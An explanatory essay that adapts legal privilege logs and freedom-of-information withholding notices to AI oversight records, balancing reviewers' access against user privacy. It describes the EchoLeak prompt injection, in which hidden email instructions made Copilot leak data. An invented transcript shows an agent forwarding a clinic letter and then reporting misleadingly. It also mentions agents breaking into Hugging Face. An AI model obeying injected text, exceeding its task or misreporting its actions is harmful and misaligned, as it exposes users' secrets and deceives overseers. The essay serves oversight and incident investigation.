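# Privilege Logs and Withholding Notices as a Model for AI Oversight Records That Protect User Privacy

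## AI logs, the people who review them, and the privilege log

AI companies store records of what people write to their systems and what the systems do in response. When an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, investigators use these records to find out what happened. The same records contain medical questions, business plans, family quarrels and many other things that people wrote believing few others would read them. Lawyers have long faced a similar problem, because a lawsuit can require a party to hand over its files even though the law protects some of their contents. They use a privilege log, which lists the withheld documents and describes each one well enough for the other side to challenge the decision to withhold it.

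The conflict is sharpest with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools such as a browser or a mailbox. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines a flaw known as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would give away confidential data when it processed the message, without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Public advisories describe what could happen but don't explain how or why the agent complied. Ezell and colleagues argue that an investigator would need the malicious email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its output to find out. After a real attack on a customer, this evidence would probably include part of the customer's mailbox.

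### What the logs contain

A conversation log is the stored text of what a user and an AI system wrote to each other. An action log records the tools an agent called, the commands it ran, the files it opened and the results that came back. A transcript is the full record of one run or session. It contains the messages and actions in order and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer or act. Ezell and colleagues use a broader term, activity log, which also includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the logs of the scaffolding, the code that connects a model to its tools.

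In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of automated auditors, the auditor receives a transcript as a series of blocks, one per message. Each block shows the sender's role, the reasoning is included under its own label, and every tool call appears as a function name with its arguments. The invented transcript below roughly follows that format, with descriptions replacing most of the text. In it, an office worker wants an agent to announce an absence.

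| Entry | What the record holds | User content or system behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Time, session number, model version | Neither: context for the rest |
| Request | The worker asks the agent to tell the team about Thursday's absence without giving the reason | User content |
| Tool call | search_mail("clinic Thursday") | System behaviour, in words that reveal user content |
| Tool result | A letter from a clinic, with the worker's name, the treatment and the date | User content |
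| Reasoning | The letter confirms the date, so forwarding it is the quickest way to inform the team | System behaviour, with user content paraphrased |
| Tool call | forward_mail(clinic letter, team list) | System behaviour |
| Tool result | Delivery to fourteen addresses | Effect of the system's behaviour |
| Reply | The agent reports that the team now knows about Thursday and does not mention the letter | System behaviour |

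The agent sent a confidential letter to fourteen colleagues and did not mention this in its reply. A reviewer who received only the two tool calls and the delivery notice would see an agent doing the ordinary work of finding and forwarding a message. To recognize the fault, the reviewer would also need to know the user's instruction and the nature of the letter, which are both user content. The reviewer would not need the worker's name or the treatment. But a developer could not produce a safe and useful copy by marking whole entries private or public, because the search term and the reasoning text both record the agent's conduct and contain the user's secret.

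Even a complete transcript has limits as evidence. Ezell and colleagues point out that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced an action, so the line about the quickest way is only a clue to the cause. Some facts also never enter the log. For example, if an agent works through a browser, screenshots may not show that someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

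### Who reviews the logs

A reviewer here is anyone who examines logs for safety, whether the developer's own staff, an outside investigator, an auditor or a regulator. Reviewers look for different things, so a record that satisfies one may be useless to another.

Staff need to know whether something is going wrong now and how to stop it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe monitoring in layers. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of pooled logs are meant to find failures that both missed. Automation still leaves gaps, and Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

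Sometimes staff must go back through old records. Anthropic began a transcript review on July 23, 2026 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding runs in which its Claude models may have reached the internet. The title of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* shows how large such a search can be. The evaluations behind the incidents ran on infrastructure with no access to customer data. This removed much of the privacy problem, and Anthropic could publish one transcript for others to analyse, which no developer could do with the clinic letter.

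An outside investigator has to reconstruct events inside a company. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises and reported what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the third for the research group Redwood Research. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. METR also wants investigators to try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs.

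Limited access restricted what the investigators could learn in six days. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), they could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also asked OpenAI for a more comprehensive set of transcripts because the first set was limited. Outside investigators therefore need to ask, as staff seldom do, whether they have been given all the relevant transcripts.

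Auditors check a developer's practice against a rule or a promise, often on a fixed schedule. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the act. Auditors are valuable largely because they can see what the public cannot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has auditors read unredacted safety information and attest that the redactions in the public version are reasonable. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes receipts that record how an AI service handled a request. End users would see short labels such as "search used", developers would see request numbers and coarse reasons, and administrators would see aggregate rates. Auditors would see the most, including the rationale for redactions and the fields left out of the users' and developers' views.

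A regulator asks whether an event meets a legal definition and whether the developer reported it in time. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act means actual harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers must report such a disruption within two days, a death within ten, and any other serious incident within fifteen. California's SB 53 covers some events before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Such deception may leave no victim or damage to inspect, so the transcript may be most of the evidence.

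### Content, metadata and the ways of holding information back

Content is what the user and the system wrote, and the files and web pages the agent read. Metadata is information about the record, such as its time, session number, model version or the user's location. Developers can often share metadata more freely, but it can still harm users. For example, a record of when and where someone visited a clinic's booking page can identify them as a patient, even with all content removed.

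Suppose a developer does not want a reviewer to read the clinic letter. It could mask the sensitive parts, replacing the name and the treatment with neutral labels. This is a form of redaction, which means removing part of a document and disclosing the rest. It could withhold the whole letter and keep the original. It could delete the letter, leaving at most a note that it once existed. Or it might never have recorded the letter, as happens under zero data retention, where the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering.

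The choice determines what anyone can check later. If the developer masked or withheld the letter but kept the original, someone with authority can still open it and settle a dispute. Deletion removes that option, and Ezell and colleagues accept that zero data retention may rule out a fuller investigation. An outside reviewer can't tell whether a missing letter was withheld or deleted, so the developer needs to say which.

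Several terms describe how easily a record can be traced to a person. In pseudonymised data, a code or invented name replaces the direct identifiers, but someone with extra information, such as the key to the codes, can still link the data to the individual. De-identified data has had identifying details removed, though some risk of re-identification may remain. Aggregated analysis studies many conversations and releases only group-level results, and differential privacy adds a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what the developer publishes. Writers use these terms loosely. Sidhu and colleagues, for example, list pseudonymisation among "rigorous anonymisation techniques", while warning that attackers have recovered sensitive information from data protected in these ways. They also concede that collecting less data can leave logs too coarse to trace an incident. In the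 invented case, a statistic on forwarded emails would protect the worker very well, but an investigator would learn almost nothing from it about why this agent forwarded this letter.

### The privilege log as an analogy

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Attorney-client privilege lets a party withhold confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. The party must still disclose that the documents exist and explain why it is withholding them, usually in a log with an entry for each document. The other side can then dispute an entry before a judge. Preparing the log can take a lot of work. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Privilege Logs* (2024), from a US legal research body, recommends agreeing on the format early, leaving some categories of document out of the log and considering alternatives to the traditional form.

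The privilege log applies to AI logs only by analogy. Most of what people type to an AI system is private but not legally privileged, and the duty to protect it comes from privacy law, contracts and the developer's own promises. A safety reviewer is not an opponent in a lawsuit and may have no judge to turn to. The procedure still carries over. The developer withholds the content, discloses that it exists, gives the reason for withholding it, and lets someone test the claim. One limit on the privilege also carries over. The court in *In re Uber Technologies, Inc* restated the rule that a party may shield communications but not the facts in them. By the same reasoning, a developer might withhold the text of the clinic letter from a reviewer, but not the fact that its agent forwarded a confidential letter to fourteen people.

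The term "privilege log" does not seem to be in common use for records of withheld AI logs. Searches of the web and research preprints found no AI law, technical standard or laboratory policy that uses it this way, though such searches can miss a clause deep in a statute or company manual. Sources that discuss AI and privilege together are usually about lawyers' own use of AI. NAAG (2026), the US National Association of Attorneys General, points readers to articles on whether using AI waives the privilege, and HaystackID's *Defensible by Design*, from a legal services vendor, recommends using AI to draft the descriptions in ordinary privilege logs.

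Parts of the procedure exist under other names. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a "redaction summary statement" on whether the companies involved removed anything important to its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators inside a company should get any information they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, in which case it should share that reason. That comes close to a withholding entry, the line in a record where the developer tells a reviewer that it is holding back an item or group of items, and why.

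### Whose secrets the developer protects

A lawyer who withholds a privileged document protects a client's secret. The client holds the privilege and can waive it, and the lawyer usually has little of their own to hide in the file. A developer that withholds a log to protect a user may also be protecting itself. The clinic letter, for example, reveals private information about the worker, but it also proves that the agent ignored an instruction and then gave a misleading reply.

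Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to want outsiders to see less. Ezell and colleagues write that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. One reason is legal exposure. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its own security consultant's report on a data breach. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, a category that companies can stretch. An article in Lawfare recounts how companies under pressure to publish have claimed secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and workplace diversity data, and it warns that even legitimate redactions could leave the public unable to judge a model's risk.

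HaystackID's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* describes how OpenAI redacted staff messages about technical issues and risks with AI models as privileged. It took a judge with access to the text to decide which privilege claims were valid. The court rejected the claim for certain messages because they neither contained nor reflected legal advice, but it upheld OpenAI's position on some other documents.

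Outside reviewers have less power to challenge redactions when they have no judge to back them. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an account from inside METR's review, describes months when only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the material, because the companies could redact anything they had shared. METR also acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. The secrets in that review were mostly the companies' own. A claim of user privacy may be harder to question, because a reviewer who doubts it can seem to be arguing against the user, who is rarely there to disagree. Charnock and colleagues would give the evaluator editorial control of the public report, so that a developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

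## How courts and freedom-of-information law make withholding checkable

When a party in a US federal civil case withholds information as privileged that the other side could otherwise demand, Rule 26(b)(5)(A) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires it to claim the privilege expressly. The party must also describe the withheld item in a way that "will enable other parties to assess the claim", without revealing the privileged content. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Invitation for Comment on Privilege Log Practice* dates this duty to 1993, when the rule was added. Before then, the federal rules did not require a party to tell the other side anything about a document it withheld as privileged.

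Requiring an express claim prevents a party from silently omitting a document, which nobody could contest without knowing it existed. The description is harder to write, because a detail that helps the challenger may also reveal part of the secret. The rule does not specify how to balance the two, and it does not mention privilege logs or list the fields they should contain. The Sedona Conference notes that some courts have accepted sworn statements instead of logs. Whatever the form, the withholding party must justify its claim. People outside the lawsuit who receive a subpoena have the same duties.

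### A sound entry and a useless one

Suppose the office worker sues the developer because its agent forwarded their clinic letter, and demands the developer's internal emails about the incident. In one of them, a manager asks the company's lawyer for advice. The developer may withhold that email but has to log it. The table gives two invented log entries for it.

| Field | Sound entry | Useless entry |
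|---|---|---|
| Date | March 14, 2026 | March 2026 |
| Type | Email, one page, no attachment | Document |
| From | Dana Ruiz, head of product | Product team |
| To | Lee Marsh, in-house lawyer | Various |
| Copied | Nobody | (blank) |
| Claim | Attorney-client privilege | Privileged and confidential |
| Description | Request for legal advice on whether the company must notify the employee whose letter the agent forwarded | Communication regarding legal issues |

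The fields correspond to the parts of the legal test. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a federal judge in New York noted that the client and lawyer must actually have kept the communication confidential, not merely intended to (Stein, 2026). The worker's lawyers can see from the sound entry that a lawyer received the email, that nobody else did, and that its stated purpose was legal advice. They could still object if, for instance, Marsh also ran the company's incident response, because the email might then have been ordinary business.

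The useless entry gives them almost no basis for assessing the claim of privilege. "Various" might include an outside contractor, whose presence could defeat the claim of confidentiality, and "legal issues" could describe much of the email in a large company. But a description can also reveal too much. If it said that Ruiz asked about notification because the team had known of the fault since February, it would disclose part of what Ruiz told the lawyer in confidence. The worker can still ask when the team learned of the fault, because the privilege does not cover that fact.

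### What each format costs and shows

According to The Sedona Conference, software can fill in most of a traditional log from the documents' metadata. The expensive parts are deciding which privilege applies and writing the description, because someone has to analyse each document. Cheaper formats reduce this work but usually give challengers less information.

| Format | Main cost | What a challenger can see | What stays hidden besides the content |
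|---|---|---|---|
| Document-by-document | Someone judges and describes every item | People, date, privilege claimed and reason for each item | Little, if the descriptions are good |
| Metadata-only | Software exports the fields | People, date, file type and often the subject line | Why the item is privileged |
| Metadata plus topic | Software exports the fields and a reviewer adds a short topic | People, date and general subject | The detailed reason |
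| Categorical | Someone defines the groups and sorts items into them | The kinds of document withheld and the reason for each kind | Whether a particular item belongs in its group |

The Sedona Conference generally prefers the metadata-plus-topic log to the traditional one because it drops the long descriptions and still lets the challenger see what each item is about. Berman's *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26* also lists "certification logs". In a 2007 Nevada case, the court accepted a certificate that the privilege review had been sufficient and an estimate of the number of withheld documents. It still required an ordinary log for any documents the party had shared with outsiders, where confidentiality was most doubtful.

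The number of documents alone evidently does not decide whether a court requires a separate log entry for each one. *Privilege and Burden* (2020), a submission by Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, cites a 2016 Tennessee case, *First Horizon v. Houston Casualty*. The plaintiffs, who wanted to avoid the expense, estimated that logging 5,941 documents one by one would take three to four weeks and cost $150,000, or about $25 each. The court still found the traditional log proportionate. In the same year, a Virginia court accepted a categorical log for only 439 documents because it thought separate entries would serve no useful purpose.

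Email chains add to the cost. Lawyers for Civil Justice point out that software can extract the sender and recipients of only the latest message, so someone must enter the earlier ones by hand if the court wants each message listed. A court in Kansas acknowledged in 2005 that this was laborious but required it anyway, to make sure parties claimed the privilege only where they needed it.

Categorical logs save the most effort when the items are alike, such as letters between a company and its outside lawyers about the lawsuit. Parties often agree to leave that group out of the log. But a category can also include documents that do not belong in it. A Tennessee court addressed this risk in 2018 when it rejected a categorical log that lacked metadata for each document and ordered the party to add it. AI developers could often provide such metadata with little effort, because their systems already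 record the time, session and tool for each step an agent takes.

### The amendments of December 2025

Lawyers had complained about privilege logs for years, and their complaints depended on whether they usually wrote the logs or received them. Lawyers for Civil Justice, whose members mostly write logs, called them expensive and of little help to courts. Lawyers who receive logs complained mainly of overclaiming, which means withholding documents that are not privileged. The American Association for Justice, an association of plaintiffs' trial lawyers, warned in *Proposed Amendments to Rules 16(b)(3) and 26(f)(3) on Privilege Logs* (2024) that a categorical log could hide important evidence in a small case where individual entries would cost little. Facciola and Redgrave, in *Personal Submission to Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*, reported "substantial frustration with the status quo"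 on both sides.

The Supreme Court of the United States (2025) adopted amendments, in force since December 1, 2025, that require the parties to discuss the format for privilege logs early but do not prescribe one. Under Rule 26(f)(3)(D), their discovery plan must state their views on the timing and method for complying with Rule 26(b)(5)(A). Rule 16(b)(3)(B)(iv) allows the judge to include the timing and method in the scheduling order. *Flipping the Script on Privilege Logging* (Redgrave, Zolner and Leibell, 2026) explains that the parties must confer at least 21 days before the scheduling conference or the due date for the order. The judge normally issues the order within 90 days of the first defendant receiving the complaint or 60 days of the first defendant appearing in the case, whichever is earlier.

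Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025), a law firm's guide, suggests that the parties use that meeting to decide which metadata fields to include, how to list message threads and attachments, whether redacted documents need their own entries, and what happens if someone misses a deadline. They can also agree to return privileged documents disclosed by mistake. Such an agreement can preserve the legal protection, but the other side may already have read the document. Berman adds that Rule 502, the evidence rule behind these agreements, covers only attorney-client privilege and trial-preparation material, so parties need other arrangements for trade secrets or other confidential information.

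The committee that drafted the amendments also recommended "rolling" production in its explanatory note, meaning that a party hands over documents in batches and describes with each batch what it has withheld. If the judge rules on a disputed kind of document after an early batch, the parties can apply the ruling to later batches.

The note itself was disputed. An early draft acknowledged that parties sometimes withhold material they are not entitled to protect, but the version published for comment left this out and kept a sentence about the high cost of compliance. The American Association for Justice objected to the imbalance, and the final note refers instead to "very large burdens for all parties". Lawyers for Civil Justice wanted the rule itself to endorse categorical logs and limit challenges, but did not get this. The standard for describing withheld material is the same as in 1993,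 so parties can still agree at the outset on a log that gives a challenger very little information.

### From objection to order

A party that doubts an entry usually writes to the other side first. The objection should identify particular entries and explain what is wrong with them, since courts can reject a vague challenge. The parties then try to narrow the dispute and take what remains to the judge in a conference or a formal motion.

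A judge who finds the log inadequate has four main options, which a West Virginia court listed in 2015. The judge can let the party write a better log, read all the withheld documents in private, read a sample of them, or treat the privilege as lost. Private reading, called *in camera* review, is the only step that lets someone outside the withholding party compare the description with the document. Because the challenger does not see the text, the judge can test the claim without destroying the confidentiality it is meant to protect.

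Private inspection takes a great deal of a judge's time. Lawyers for Civil Justice quote an earlier Sedona Conference paper saying that many judges find such inspection almost always necessary because the logs contain so little information. They also quote Judge Paul Grimm, who called it "an enormous burden" that the parties seem not to worry about. A good log can settle the easy claims, which helps the challenger and leaves the judge with fewer documents to read.

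Authors and news publishers accuse OpenAI of using their work without permission in the copyright cases in which the company redacted staff messages. In October 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ruled on a group of OpenAI's privilege claims. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that she rejected the claims for most of the requested documents. One of the documents was similar to an AI log: a spreadsheet of prompts and their outputs. According to HaystackID, OpenAI argued that its employees and lawyers had written the prompts after in-house counsel told them to work together on copyright compliance, and that the spreadsheet included requests for legal advice.

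Wang found little in the spreadsheet to support this. It was not labeled privileged or confidential and contained no comments from in-house lawyers. Two entries suggested contacting in-house counsel, but Wang did not think this was enough. She treated the spreadsheet as a business document that did not become privileged just because lawyers had helped develop it. OpenAI's explanation might have looked plausible as a log entry, and its weakness became clear only when the judge compared it with the spreadsheet.

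OpenAI also claimed privilege for a whole channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, because its general counsel had directed staff to set it up for legal advice. Wang assessed the messages one by one and upheld the claim for some but not others. Wang also ruled that other messages, about model safety and training, were not privileged. In these, employees discussed not following legal advice, without saying what the advice was. The rulings suggest that a developer could not justify withholding a long transcript just by naming the confidential project it came from, because some of the transcript's messages might be harmless.

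### When a party loses the privilege

The most severe outcome is waiver, in which the party loses the privilege and must disclose the document even if the original claim was valid. Courts mostly reserve it for bad faith, repeated failure or long delay. The Sedona Conference cites a federal appeals court that found waiver when a sophisticated litigant delivered its log five months late. Another appeals court reversed a blanket waiver imposed for defects in a log, because nobody had found bad faith. More often, the judge orders a better description or reads the documents.

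A later dispute in the OpenAI litigation depended on this question. In 2018 an employee downloaded pirated books, which OpenAI used to make two training datasets. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. In March 2024 OpenAI's lawyers told the plaintiffs that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". The company then argued that its reasons for the deletion were privileged, and in June 2025 it tried to replace its earlier letters with versions that did not mention non-use. In November 2025 Wang held that OpenAI had lost its privilege over 2022 communications about the deletion, partly because the company had made "a moving target" of its claims.

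Stein, the district judge who reviewed Wang's decision, set it aside in February 2026. In his view, OpenAI had disclosed nothing privileged, because its statement about non-use revealed no legal advice. The company had also consistently claimed privilege for its communications with lawyers about the deletion. Stein did call its later claim that there were no non-privileged reasons "inartful", and he found that its lawyers had improperly told a witness not to answer a question about non-privileged facts. He did not think these faults justified waiver, and contrasted them with a 2014 case in which a party's first log lacked detail and its revised log added new claims.

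Wang had also read a sample of the documents in private to decide whether OpenAI had used its lawyers' advice to further a crime, which would have removed the protection. She concluded that the plaintiffs had not shown this, and Stein agreed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court also ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the same litigation, but the objection there concerned users' privacy rather than legal privilege.

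### Indexes and marked deletions under freedom-of-information law

Requests for government records raise a similar problem. The US Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a right to federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions for matters such as national security, trade secrets and personal privacy. If the requester sues, the agency has to justify what it withheld. But only the agency has seen the records, so the requester has to argue about documents without knowing what they contain.

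The standard remedy comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The commission refused and defended its refusal in general terms. The federal appeals court in Washington objected that the requester could not argue against such a general defense and that the judge would have to search a mass of documents without help. It required the government to justify its withholding in detail, divide the justification into manageable parts, and provide an index linking each part to the passages it covered. Lawyers now call this a Vaughn index.

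An entry in such an index might read: "Document 7, page 3, second paragraph. Name and home address of a person who complained to the agency. Exemption 6, personal privacy. Disclosure would identify the person and reveal nothing about the agency's work." This is more precise than the entries in many privilege logs because it identifies the paragraph withheld. The Act requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so a justification for the whole document would not be enough if only one paragraph was sensitive.

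Over time, courts have made the index easier to produce. In *Judicial Watch v. FDA* (2006), the same appeals court allowed an agency to link documents to exemptions in its index and explain what the documents had in common in a separate sworn statement. In large cases, courts may also accept an index of a representative sample. The agency can then avoid repeating the same explanation, as long as a reader can still connect each withheld passage to a specific reason.

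Most requesters never see a Vaughn index, because agencies normally prepare one only after a lawsuit begins, but they get a simpler notice straight away. The agency must mark on the released record how much it deleted and which exemption it relied on, at the place of the deletion if this is technically feasible. For example, a blacked-out paragraph might have "(b)(6)", the code for personal privacy, beside it. If the agency withholds whole records, it must make a reasonable effort to estimate their volume and give the requester that estimate. It may leave out these details if including them would harm the interest that the exemption protects. California's SB 53 puts a related duty on AI developers that redact their published safety documents.

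This arrangement saves money because the agency gives every requester a visible mark, which is cheap to make, and writes a full justification only for the few who go to court. An AI developer could do the same with the clinic letter. The reviewer's copy might show that the developer had masked two lines containing a name and a medical treatment, and the developer could explain further if the reviewer objected.

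### When the existence of a record is the secret

Sometimes an accurate index would reveal what the agency needs to hide. If someone asks the FBI for its investigation file on a neighbour, the answer "file withheld for privacy" reveals that the FBI investigated the neighbour. The agency may then "neither confirm nor deny" that it has any such records. It has to give the same answer when no file exists, because otherwise people would learn that this answer means there is a file.

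Lawyers call a refusal to confirm or deny that records exist a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in a secret attempt to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the agency's efforts to stop the press reporting on the ship, and the CIA would not say whether it had any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency could keep secret whether the records existed, but had to justify the secrecy publicly in as much detail as possible before the judge considered further evidence in private.

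The response also has limits. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the same court refused to let the CIA say that it could neither confirm nor deny having records about drone strikes. Senior officials had already spoken publicly about the strikes, so it was implausible that the agency had no interest in them. The CIA could still seek to withhold individual records, but it had to justify doing so.

Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public authority normally has two separate duties, to say whether it holds the requested information and to provide it. If it refuses, it must give the requester a notice that names the exemption and, unless this is obvious, explains why it applies. A dissatisfied requester can complain to the independent Information Commissioner, who can check the claim without a lawsuit by demanding to see the material, and can order its release.

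An AI developer could reasonably refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if a reviewer asked whether a named person had discussed addiction treatment with a chatbot. That reply would be much harder to defend if the reviewer asked how many transcripts of an incident the developer had withheld, since a number rarely identifies anyone. Because the reply gives a challenger less information than any log entry, the developer should have to show that revealing whether the record exists would itself expose a person.

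### How the practice fails

The most familiar failure is boilerplate. Busy reviewers, or software, attach the same description to hundreds of entries, which makes the log long but uninformative. A federal court in Washington complained in 2012 of a log that repeated part of its description in "entry after entry", and concluded that the modern privilege log was "as expensive to produce as it is useless". The usual penalty probably encourages boilerplate, because a party risks little by submitting a poor log if the court is likely to respond by asking for a better one.

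Parties overclaim privilege for several reasons. The American Association for Justice reports that companies often copy lawyers on routine emails about products and design in the hope of shielding them. It also blames rushed reviewers, who withhold a document when in doubt. The association represents lawyers who have an interest in seeing more documents, but a lawyer at Reed Smith, a firm on the other side of many of these disputes, told a rules hearing much the same thing. He described temporary staff who review 50 documents an hour for both relevance and privilege. Some of the resulting claims are absurd, such as one HaystackID mentions for a photograph of a toilet.

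Companies may also route safety work through lawyers to keep it confidential. The American Association for Justice cites litigation over a data breach at the hotel group Marriott, in which the court found that an outside firm's incident response was mainly business work that would have happened without lawyers. An AI developer investigating a serious failure has the same temptation to put a lawyer in charge and then withhold the findings.

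Even an accurate log can arrive too late. The American Association for Justice says that errors often come to light only after lawyers have questioned the key witnesses, who may then have to testify again. The 2025 amendments address this problem, but they depend on the parties raising it before they know which documents will matter. Delay could do more harm in a safety investigation. If a reviewer publishes a report and then learns that the developer wrongly withheld a transcript, the reviewer may have to withdraw a conclusion that others have already acted on.

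Logging documents individually also becomes slow and expensive when there are many of them. At the rate from the Tennessee case, logging 300,000 documents would cost about $7.6 million, and reviewers working at 50 an hour would need 6,000 hours just to read them. Lawyers for Civil Justice argue that most of this work is wasted, because privileged documents rarely affect the outcome of a case. They propose starting with a summary log and adding detail only for the documents that seem important. But a challenger has to pick out those documents from the summary, and may miss them if the summary is vague.

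Logging costs would be even higher for AI transcripts. Anthropic's search in July 2026 covered 481 million transcripts. If a developer withheld one in a thousand of that many transcripts from an outside reviewer, logging them individually at $25 each would cost about $12 million. Developers would have to generate most entries automatically and write explanations only for transcripts that a reviewer disputes or that are randomly sampled.

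## Deciding which records to keep, for how long and where

A privilege log can only list documents that someone has kept. US courts therefore expect a party to stop routine deletions once it can foresee a lawsuit, and Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge act against a party that lost electronic records it should have preserved. Until they can foresee a lawsuit, AI developers mostly choose for themselves what to record.

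### What an investigator needs

An agent's model, filters or tool connections can fail, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component. The table applies their list to the clinic letter.

| Record | What it could show about the forwarded letter |
|---|---|
| User's request, system prompt and files read | Whether the worker's instruction was clear, and whether the developer's standing instructions conflicted with it |
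| Reasoning text | A clue to whether the agent overlooked the instruction or noticed it and went ahead |
| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | What the agent forwarded, and to whom |
| Logs of filters and other scaffolding | Whether anything checked outgoing mail, and with what result |
| Versions, settings and change logs | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
| Tool permissions, state and errors | How the agent got into the mailbox and what it could do there |
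| Times and session identifiers | The order of events, and which records belong together |

Investigators can also use the recorded versions and settings to rerun the incident. To do this, they need the same model version and software, and sometimes access to the model itself.

A developer also has to be able to find the right transcript. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a format for logging the work of coding agents that links each session to the outcome it affected, such as a change to a program. Without that link, they write, a transcript is "only a pile of logs". The format has optional fields for the session that started the current one, the model requested and the model that answered, as the two models may differ. For the office agent, the equivalent would be a link from the forwarded email to the session that sent it. Kainan and Hershman also want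 the logs stored where the agent can't reach them. They describe a design and report no results from using it.

A developer can keep a complete record without showing it to everyone. Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report could contain a redacted log, while the developer keeps the full version for investigators who need more.

### A default period, extended when something goes wrong

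Complete logs are expensive to store and risky to hold, and EU privacy law limits how long a company may keep personal data. As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete activity logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs further investigation. They base this on Anthropic's practice at the time, which was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies.

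Suppose the agent forwarded the clinic letter on March 10, 2026, and the developer deletes logs after 30 days. A manager was asking the company's lawyer about the incident on March 14, so the developer had almost four weeks to suspend deletion. If nobody had noticed until the worker complained on April 20, the transcript would have been deleted eleven days earlier. The proposal works only if someone discovers the incident within the default period, and the agent's misleading reply made that less likely.

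The developer also has to decide which records to preserve. This worker's session would show what happened to them. To find out whether the agent had done the same to others, investigators would also need sessions from people who have not complained, in which the same version of the agent used the mail tool.

Ezell and colleagues would allow longer storage from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. Agents with access to a user's mailbox seem reasonable to include too. But logs from these settings often contain the most private material.

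### The EU AI Act's minimum

The EU AI Act sets a legal minimum for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation using the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

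These duties were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for the products. A company should check the Act's current text before planning around these proposed dates.

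Six months is much longer than the 30 days common among AI developers, so a company using a model for hiring could not rely on the model developer's copy. But the Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Other systems might comply with a log of events that leaves out the reasoning text and much of the conversation. An ordinary office assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act might not require anyone to keep the record of the forwarded letter.

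### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In 2026 the main dispute over retention was about business customers with zero data retention, which Anthropic and OpenAI offered to approved organisations. On June 9 Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and outputs from these models, and from later ones with similar capabilities, for 30 days on every platform. The change did not affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

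Under the policy, no Anthropic employee can read the text by default. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it for potential harm. Every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic says it has never trained its models on business customers' data without explicit permission.

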